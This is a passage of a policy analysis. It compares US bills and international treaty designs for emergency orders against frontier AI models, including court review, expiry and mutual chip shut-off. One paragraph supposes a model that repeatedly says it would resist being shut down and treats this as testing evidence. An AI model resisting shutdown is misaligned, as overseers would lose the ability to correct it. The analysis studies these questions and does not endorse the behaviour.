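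Ball's commission couldn't do much to the president's critic. It could revoke the licence of the private regulator that certified the company, but that would also hurt the regulator's other clients, if it had any. In the emergency, the regulator could withdraw the company's certificate, and the company would then face lawsuits for later misuse. That is a strong incentive to pull the model, but if the company thought the danger was exaggerated, nobody could force it to do so before the first attack.

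Auditors can also fear the government. Under the FRONTIER Act, an under secretary appointed by the commerce secretary grants and revokes verifiers' licences. A commerce secretary who wanted a bad report on the rival's model might only need to remind the verifier of this. The licensing power would be safer with a commission like Ball's, because no single politician would appoint all its members.

### Dividing the decision

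An official who both tests a model and decides what happens to it can adjust the test to fit the decision. The FRONTIER Act formally separates the two jobs but still leaves the decision to one person, the secretary. The secretary must consult the under secretary before making a finding, but may ignore the advice and doesn't need a verifier to agree. Amodei's phrase "in light of third-party assessment" leaves unclear whether the government could block a model that had passed the assessment.

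The AI policy writer Anton Leicht makes a broader case for dividing authority. In *Locked Down*, he expects the national security agencies to take control of frontier AI regardless of what anyone argues, because the dangers are real and frightened politicians will want action. He thinks companies already comply with informal requests because they fear something worse. Under the executive order of June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) helps decide which models count as a security matter, and the government can see those models before the public does. Once officials have that access, they can delay a model without forbidding it, by testing slowly and replying late.

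Secrecy then makes the arrangement hard to reverse, because the agencies can say that only they have the necessary knowledge, and nobody without a security clearance can check. Leicht would divide power in three ways:

- Between intelligence and civilian agencies. If a civilian body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation stays involved, Congress can still see what is going on.
- Between the president and Congress. Leicht wants a minimal law quickly, even an imperfect one, and considers the FRONTIER Act the best candidate. He worries that a law passed after a shock would give the executive more power, as the Patriot Act did.
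- Between the government and outsiders. If private evaluators are better at testing models than the NSA, officials will find it hard to argue that the work belongs inside an intelligence agency.

He also likes the comparison with the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and can demand evidence but can't regulate anyone. An investigator like that could have examined the claims about Fable without the power to withdraw it.

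Whether division helps depends on how many of the bodies have to agree. Suppose there are three, each of which has a 30% chance of going along with the president's pretext and a 90% chance of recognising a real danger in time. If they judge independently, the results are:

| Rule for stopping a model | Pretext succeeds | Dangerous model stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides alone | 30% | 90% |
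| Any one of three is enough | 66% | 99.9% |
| Two of three must agree | 22% | 97% |
| All three must agree | 3% | 73% |

Abuse becomes much easier when several agencies can each stop a model on their own, because the president needs only one to cooperate. The United States was roughly in this position in 2026, with the Pentagon and the Commerce Department acting under different laws. Requiring unanimous agreement protects the rival very well but leaves the hospitals exposed about a quarter of the time. Requiring two out of three to agree protects both the rival and the hospitals better than a single decision-maker does.

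The last result depends heavily on the three bodies being independent. If the president can dismiss all three heads, they will probably all give the same answer, and three bodies are little better than one. Leicht's division between civilian and intelligence agencies is the weakest of his three because both answer to the president. Giving a vote to a licensed verifier, or to a commission with members chosen by Congress, would be a stronger check. Agreement also takes time, so it would be reasonable to let one official act alone for a few days and require a second signature after that.

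States could also check the regulator, at least on what the public gets to know. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could ask to receive incident reports and could sue companies that broke the reporting rules. But the bill as introduced would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas that SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 cover. According to Broadband Breakfast, an outline that Trahan published on November 19 would keep stronger state laws and override only weaker ones, but no new bill text had followed a week later. Lieu says he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a maximum.

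### How quickly a court can act

The FRONTIER Act lets the government act immediately but keeps ordinary judicial review out for weeks. In the pretext case, events might go like this:

- Day 0: The secretary serves a provisional order, without warning if the danger seems too urgent for one. The company must stop selling the model.
- Day 10: This is the company's last chance to ask for a hearing. The secretary, or a hearing officer whom the secretary chooses, hears the case. The government has to show "adequate evidence".
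- Day 40: If the company waited until day 10, the secretary must decide by now.
- Day 45: The provisional order lapses unless the secretary has replaced it with a final one, which lasts another 90 days. Only now can the company ask a court to review the decision.

The court must set a timetable within ten days of the company's complaint but has no deadline for ruling. In the earlier example, a company loses $50 million a week, so after ten weeks holding out costs more than giving in to a $500 million demand. The first 45 days would cost about $320 million. The judge would then have 25 days to rule before giving in became cheaper.

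The bill makes a narrowly worded exception for some constitutional claims. Courts could immediately hear a claim that the law itself, or the secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. A claim that officials used a valid law to punish a critic might not qualify. Anthropic won that claim in California, and the president's critic would need it more than any other.

The Kill Switch Act would let a company challenge an order immediately in the appeals court in Washington. The company could also ask the secretary within 48 hours to reconsider, and five days of silence would count as a refusal. But the order would stay in force meanwhile, and the bill gives the court no deadline.

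Congress could combine an immediate order with a hearing before an independent judge within five days. American courts already issue temporary restraining orders, which normally expire after 14 days, to prevent harm while a judge considers the case. With a similar limit, an order issued on a pretext would cost the company about $100 million instead of $320 million. The hospitals would lose nothing in the first two weeks, and their evidence is simple because the testers could show the judge the trick.

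A danger that depends on disputed forecasts would be harder for a court to assess. A judge with no technical training might allow the release of a dangerous model, or might defer to the government, as the D.C. Circuit largely did in the Pentagon case. The FRONTIER Act's standard of review encourages deference, because the court decides only whether the secretary's decision was arbitrary, not whether it was right. Court-appointed experts would help with both problems. Amodei also suggests that anyone facing government action should have access to AI at least as capable as what the government uses against them, which would most help a small developer without a large legal team.

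Congress could go further and require a judge's approval before any order, as with a search warrant. Judges can approve urgent warrants overnight, so this might delay an emergency order by less than a day. But the judge would probably hear only from the government, which is how the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court came to approve the bulk collection of phone records. Having an independent lawyer argue against every request would make the hearing a real check on the government.

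### Expiry dates and votes in Congress

A competitor may overtake a model within months, so a president who can hold it back for half a year has done most of the damage even if the order then expires. The FRONTIER Act's two periods already add up to 135 days, and the secretary may renew a final order every 90 days for as long as the danger supposedly lasts. Each renewal requires a new written finding based on current facts. That is better than the Kill Switch Act, which sets no end date, but the official who issued the order also decides whether to renew it. American presidents have renewed some national emergencies for decades on similar terms.

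An expiry date restrains officials much more if someone else has to approve the renewal. Congress is the obvious choice, but the power to cancel an order isn't enough. Since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress has had to pass a law to cancel an order, and the president can veto that law. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so the president and 34 senators could keep the order in force.

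An order could instead lapse unless Congress approved it within, say, 60 days. Either chamber could then end the order by doing nothing. This would protect the president's critic fairly well, unless the president's party controlled both chambers and was willing to help him. But Congress often fails to act, even on real dangers. If the company still hadn't fixed the hospital trick after 60 days, a dispute over an unrelated budget could delay the vote and put the model back on sale. Congress could guard against that by letting a court extend the order when the government proves that the danger continues.

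The FRONTIER Act gives Congress only information. The secretary must report each order within three days and explain within seven days why it ended. In the pretext case, an opposition party with a majority on one of the committees could hold hearings and embarrass the officials, but it couldn't put the model back on the market.

### Protecting what models say

None of the designs described here clearly forbids a regulator from acting against a model because of the views in its answers. The FRONTIER Act protects against this indirectly, because its list of risks doesn't include political persuasion. A direct rule would forbid any order based on those views, and would let a company go to court immediately if it had evidence that they were the real reason for an order. The rule might also protect a developer's decision to train a model to refuse certain work, which the Kill Switch Act's definition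 of loss of control doesn't protect.

Such a rule would have to exclude technical help with weapons. Otherwise, a company might argue that the government was censoring speech by restricting instructions for a hospital attack. The rule could also interfere with safety testing. If a model repeatedly generates statements that it would resist being shut down, an inspector should be able to use them as evidence, even though they look like opinions. Legislators could allow them as evidence of what the model is likely to do, but not as a sufficient reason for an order.

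An official can show favouritism without blocking a model completely, because a FRONTIER Act order may restrict particular people, uses or means of access. In the emergency, the secretary could use such an order to block new and anonymous customers while letting hospitals keep using the model. But the president could also use one to let his political allies keep a model that his opponents had lost. Congress could prevent the president's use while preserving the secretary's by letting orders distinguish between customers by their security precautions but not by who they are.

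### Closing the other routes

The FRONTIER Act would also make the emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could ask a court to stop any such restriction imposed under another law. If Fable was large enough to count as a frontier model, the Act would probably have ruled out the export controls of June 2026, at least in the form officials chose.

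However, the clause depends on the reason officials give. It wouldn't apply if the Pentagon called a company an unreliable supplier or the Federal Trade Commission accused it of deceiving customers. A clause covering every action that keeps a model off the market would close this gap, but it could also interfere with ordinary fraud cases and with the army's freedom to choose its suppliers. Congress could exempt decisions about what an agency buys, while covering any attempt to stop others from buying the same model. Without a provision like this, a president who couldn't prove the hacking danger could drop the claim and have the company declared a supply chain risk.

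## International oversight: who decides, and what binds them

A law in one country can't stop a developer in another, so people who want to hold back frontier AI everywhere usually propose a treaty. A treaty binds states that have agreed to it, and they carry it out through their own laws and courts. If one of them breaks the treaty, the others have to decide whether to respond. Critics often take this as a proposal for world government, but a world government could tax people, make laws for them and send its own police to arrest them, even if their own country objected.

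MIRI's draft is a treaty in this sense. Its technical body would employ inspectors but have no police or army, and it would rely mostly on national intelligence agencies to detect cheating. But a treaty can concentrate a lot of power. For example, any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto enforcement action against itself.

How much power an AI treaty concentrates depends mainly on who votes, who gets the information, who can shut systems down and who can leave. MIRI's draft and the AI Futures Project's Plan A differ on all four:

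| | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to forbid | An Executive Council, at first the United States and China, which must both agree | Nobody in particular, because governments bargain over each case |
| Who gets the information | The technical body passes everything to the United States and China | The public sees the research, and each power audits the other's data centres |
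| Who can shut systems down | The technical body can pause a training run, and any member may attack a forbidden project as a last resort | The United States and China can each halt the other's chips |
| Who can leave | Any member, after 12 months' notice and without its large chip clusters | Either power, at the risk that the other halts its chips |

### The Executive Council

Under MIRI's draft, each Council member can block any new decision and veto the technical body. Other countries can suggest changes and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote. An amendment takes effect as soon as the Council agrees on it, so the United States and China could rewrite everyone else's obligations. By contrast, an amendment to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty binds only the states that ratify it.

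Scher and colleagues defend the small Council by arguing that it reflects who leads in AI and can change the rules quickly. They expect other powerful states to negotiate for seats, although MIRI's *Summary* (2026) allows that the Council may never have more than two members. A different draft, *Article III* on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives ordinary members much more say. A conference of all the parties would set policy, control the budget and elect the Council. That would disperse power better, but Washington and Beijing would have to accept that other countries could outvote them.

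A larger Council need not be slower. Suppose that each member, judging independently, has an 80% chance of accepting a justified change and a 30% chance of accepting an unjustified one. If a Council has two members and both must agree, it will pass 64% of justified changes and 9% of unjustified ones. If it has five members and all must agree, it will pass only 33% and 0.2%. If only four of the five must agree, it will pass 74% and 3%, which is better than the two-member Council on both counts. However, it would be hard to find five states that judge independently.

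The treaty has no end date, and the existing rules stay in force if the two members disagree. Either member could therefore keep the limits in place worldwide after everyone else had concluded that the danger was over. Neither could tighten the limits alone for more than thirty days. The Council protects reasonably well against overreach by one superpower, but not against overreach by both acting together.

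It is also weakest when a Council member is accused of cheating. A surprise inspection requires the Council's consensus, and a finding that somebody broke the treaty apparently does too. The draft doesn't bar the accused member from voting, so a Council member such as China could block an inspection on its own territory, whereas a country outside the Council, such as Brazil, could only object to particular inspectors.

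Scher and colleagues rely on the United States and China to watch each other. The technical body must give both countries all the information it receives, unfiltered, and each runs its own intelligence effort. Other members are not entitled to the same access, so American and Chinese officials could learn about a French company's training run while the French government learned little about American or Chinese ones. Inspectors may not take data off site, which makes theft harder, but a skilled engineer could still remember ideas seen during an inspection.

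The draft also allows a member with credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence to respond with cyberattacks or military strikes if milder measures fail, or sooner in an emergency. Unauthorised training above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. The attacker must publish its reasons, may not annex territory or seek regime change, and must stop once the threat is gone. The Council reviews the attack afterwards, but the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

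Scher and colleagues reply that states already do this, citing the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the June 2025 air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. They think explicit conditions would help prevent abuse. That is plausible, since other governments could compare the published reasons with the evidence. But members would also promise not to retaliate against a justified attack, so a country that attacked on a pretext would have a better legal excuse than it has now.

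A country that left the proposed treaty would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. It could still face an attack if it worked towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want leaving to be difficult because North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then built nuclear weapons. Countries that never joined wouldn't be allowed such hardware either. A middle-sized country would therefore have to choose between accepting rules written largely by two other countries and having very little advanced computing.

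*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes an easier exit. A state could withdraw after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. A new organisation would specify when the limits could be relaxed, so members wouldn't have to leave to get looser rules. Moving to the next phase would require every signatory's agreement or, if that seemed too hard to get, the agreement of a chosen group. An easy exit restrains whoever runs the treaty, because members can threaten to leave. But if four months were long enough to gain a decisive lead in AI, that threat could destroy the treaty.

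### The procedure Plan A lacks

In *Executive summary*, the blogger hardlyworking1 describes Plan A, under which countries would first declare their computing power and pause all new training runs. After long negotiations, they would resume training under shared rules, and companies would publish their methods. The plan leaves governments to settle later disputes by bargaining.

Under the plan in *AI 2040*, the world generally bans whatever a majority of nations considers unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout". In an example set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for an AI to keep learning while people use it. Because research is public, experts everywhere notice. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, but American regulators want to ban it, because testing a model before release is much less useful if the model can acquire new abilities later. The US president calls Xi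 Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi eventually accepts a ban that applies to both countries.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls this half a deal because the plan explains in detail how each power could cripple the other's computing, but not how they would decide what to allow. Agreements normally narrow what people fight about. The paper's example is the World Trade Organization, whose dispute procedures are supposed to produce different results from a contest of strength. The paper predicts "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis" if the plan has nothing similar.

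The critic doesn't think the lack of a tie-breaking rule is an oversight. Any rule that suited the United States would tend to be unacceptable to China, and vice versa, and neither would be happy to give other countries the casting vote. Even if the bargaining went smoothly, nobody has shown that the most powerful countries would make wise decisions about AI.

A member of the AI Futures Project replied that they had debated how much structure to include and thought they had made the right choice. They would gladly adopt a better procedure if somebody proposed one, and might work on it more themselves. They argued that open research and mutual shut-off would still be a big improvement on the present, even if governments had to improvise in each dispute. The critic answered that the missing structure would stop governments from signing, because officials would be exchanging a vague risk from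 AI for the definite risk that their main rival could wreck their economy.

The reply is right that American and Chinese leaders already bargain without rules, but today neither has a switch that turns off the other's data centres. The critic uses the WTO as an example, but a written procedure binds great powers only while they find it useful. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

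Even a simple default rule would help. For example, a disputed method could stay illegal for six months while jointly appointed experts tested it, and then become legal unless both governments extended the ban. Everyone would then know what happened if the talks failed. But any default favours one side, because the more reckless country can block a ban if disputed methods are legal until both agree to ban them, and the more cautious country can block approval if the methods are illegal until both agree to allow them. Choosing the default is probably the hardest thing for the two governments to settle, and more inspections would not resolve it.

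Plan A's supporters call its verification "trustless", meaning that it should work even if each side expects the other to cheat. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the two governments would still have to trust the inspectors, the standards of evidence and whoever resolves disputes. Monitoring can show that a country has broken a rule, but it can't give either country a reason to stay in the agreement as technology and leaders change. The team behind the plan gives something like it only a 5–20% chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo.

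### Mutual shut-off

Plan A needs the shut-off partly because the plan itself creates a danger. The world keeps building AI chips while governments hold back AI research, so if the deal collapsed, a country could use the huge stock of chips to improve its AI extremely fast. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that the importance of this danger depends on how risky AI would be without a deal. If an uncontrolled race is already 99% likely to cause human extinction, a faster race can hardly make things worse. If the risk is only 10%, and a shortage of chips would otherwise have kept progress slow, the stockpile could make things much worse.

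The proposed remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction". In Forethought's illustration, the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and its chips need regular encrypted "continue" messages from China to keep running. If the United States breaks the deal, it loses its computing power before it can use that power to get ahead. For the threat to be mutual, the United States needs similar control over China's chips.

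The model for this is nuclear deterrence, which has a fairly clear warning signal. Radar can detect incoming missiles, each side knows that the other has radar, and each knows that the other knows. The critic asks how well deterrence would have worked if the only warning had come from a panel of experts notorious for disagreeing. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, raises a similar concern about proposals to deter a race to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage AI projects.

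An example with invented numbers shows why the quality of the signal matters so much. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any year that the other country is dangerously breaking the deal. Monitoring catches 90% of violations but also raises a false alarm in 5% of years without a violation. In a given year, the chance of a true alarm is then 1.8% and the chance of a false one is 4.9%, so only about 27% of alarms are real. If the false alarm rate were 0.01% instead of 5%, more than 99% of alarms would be real.

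A president who receives an alarm of the first kind has no good option. Shutting down both economies would probably be a mistake, but waiting for better evidence gives a government that is cheating more time. A government might cheat because it expects the experts to argue for months. It might also use the switch in a trade dispute and cite an alarm as its excuse, and other countries would struggle to prove it was lying.

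The contrast with nuclear weapons isn't quite as sharp as the critic suggests. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that didn't exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had to guess that the report was false. A mistaken shut-off would kill far fewer people than a mistaken nuclear attack. That makes the threat of a shut-off easier to believe, but also makes leaders more likely to carry it out for a poor reason.

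Much would depend on whether the switch destroyed the chips or only suspended them. A one-week suspension would give inspectors time to investigate, and an innocent country would get its computing back. Even a suspension would be dangerous if hospitals and power grids depended on the same chips, so they would need a separate supply of chips, too small for a large training run.

### Safeguards that governments could leave out

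Even if the two governments agreed on how to settle disputes, they might still agree to something worse for everyone else. The commenter who imagined Plan A without zero data retention worried about this, because any plan that spreads power has a similar version that leaves power with the governments carrying it out, and those governments negotiate the terms.

The argument works only for safeguards that the governments can remove without breaking the deal. Some of them are hard to remove, because a rival would refuse to continue without them:

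| Safeguard | Would a rival government insist on it? | What the governments could still drop |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign inspectors in data centres | Yes, to rule out secret training runs | Telling the public what the inspectors find |
| Shared research | Yes, to judge whether new methods are dangerous | Publishing it for everyone else |
| Asylum for whistleblowers | Yes, if they reveal cheating | Protection for people who reveal spying on citizens |
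| Operating licences signed by several states | Yes, if the chips stop without them | The independence of the states that sign |
| Zero data retention | No | All of it |
| A ban on using the monitoring against political opponents | No | All of it |

Rival governments have good reasons to protect themselves from each other, but few to protect each other's citizens. The deal therefore gives them an incentive to support the safeguards that check a government from outside, while privacy and political freedom depend largely on goodwill. MIRI's draft has the same weakness. It promises whistleblowers asylum abroad, which a rival would gladly offer to somebody with evidence of a hidden data centre. It also forbids retaliation at home, but a foreign government would find that ban much harder to enforce.

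Legislators and engineers could make some of the weaker safeguards harder to remove. Engineers could build the monitoring equipment so that it cannot read conversations. For example, the jointly verified data centre in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's scheme could run privacy-preserving computations. If that were the only equipment both sides trusted, neither could start reading the other's traffic without a new negotiation. But each could still install ordinary surveillance equipment at home, with or without a treaty.

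A national law could make the inspectors' powers depend on the privacy rules, so that repealing the rules would also end the powers. A government that wanted to keep the powers without the rules would have to go back to the legislature, which would at least make the change public. This safeguard would be much more effective in a country with independent courts than in China.

Smaller countries could also demand safeguards if the two powers needed something from them. A Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that produce the most advanced chips, and most AI chips come from Taiwan. The Netherlands could agree to cooperate only if there were privacy protections, and allow inspections of its factories only if it got a seat on the Council. Its bargaining power would be greatest before it signed and would shrink if the United States or China learned to make the machines.

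The commenter thought that only a long halt to AI development could avoid concentrating power. But a halt could also concentrate power if its enforcers exempted themselves. MIRI's draft treaty lets the technical body approve training above the limit for activities that its director considers safe, subject to a veto by the Council, which appoints the director and can dismiss them. If the United States and China both wanted a joint superintelligence project, no other party to the treaty could vote against it. The draft forbids such work, so they would have to misuse the exemption, but they would also be the ones deciding whether it had been misused.

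A member of the AI Futures Project replied to the commenter that power can be more or less concentrated, and that several governments, some of them democratic, are far less dangerous than one global dictator. This is a fair reason to prefer Plan A to a race that one company or country might win, but it doesn't justify leaving the privacy rules until after the governments have signed.

### One institution or several

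In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp drew on the history of international rules for trade, security and the environment to examine whether the world needs one main AI organisation or can manage with many. A single organisation has more political influence and avoids duplicated work, and small countries can more easily afford to attend one set of meetings than ten. But it can also be slow and brittle, and strict rules tend to put countries off joining.

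An international organisation with many members can be slow to reach agreement. In 1947, 23 countries agreed on tariff cuts in about seven months, whereas the Uruguay Round of trade talks, which ended with 123 countries, took more than seven years. A treaty on AI might be out of date before that many governments had agreed on it.

When there are many organisations, governments can choose the one that suits them. Powerful countries often do this to avoid strict rules, but weaker countries can also do it to get round a body that ignores them. Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could be useful, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than having none. Their study predates today's frontier models and doesn't cover mutual shut-off. Still, their warning applies strongly to MIRI's Council, because the Council would be very hard to replace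 if it turned out badly.

Some proposals would have governments build advanced AI together instead of only regulating it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively argues that a joint government project would be better than regulated private companies or a UN-led project. A UN-led project would have more legitimacy and be more likely to include China, but the Security Council could paralyse it, and it would have to make more concessions to authoritarian countries. Compared with private companies, a joint project could reduce racing, but it would make abuse of power easier.

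### Where governments stood in late 2026

The American government opposes global AI institutions. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He repeated the message at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. That month the UN General Assembly appointed a scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel can summarise evidence but can't tell governments what to do.

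China has been friendlier to global institutions, at least in public. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Proposing one does not commit China to accepting foreign inspectors in its data centres.

The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, so there is very little to enforce. The United States and China didn't sign.

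On November 23, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He can propose a framework but can't impose it. The Security Council can issue binding orders, but the United States and China can each veto them.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a binding AI treaty for signature in 2024. The treaty leaves enforcement to its members and doesn't require them to apply it to national security. None of these initiatives gives an international body the power to inspect a data centre or stop a training run against a government's will.

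The United States opposes UN oversight but could still make a deal with China. The Institute for Progress wants Washington to use its existing AI dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them. It was responding to a July 2026 call for international pacing from more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies. Talks between two governments can move faster than talks at the UN, but no other country would be there to ask for safeguards. The engineers who design the verification equipment may also decide what it can read long before any legislature votes on a treaty.
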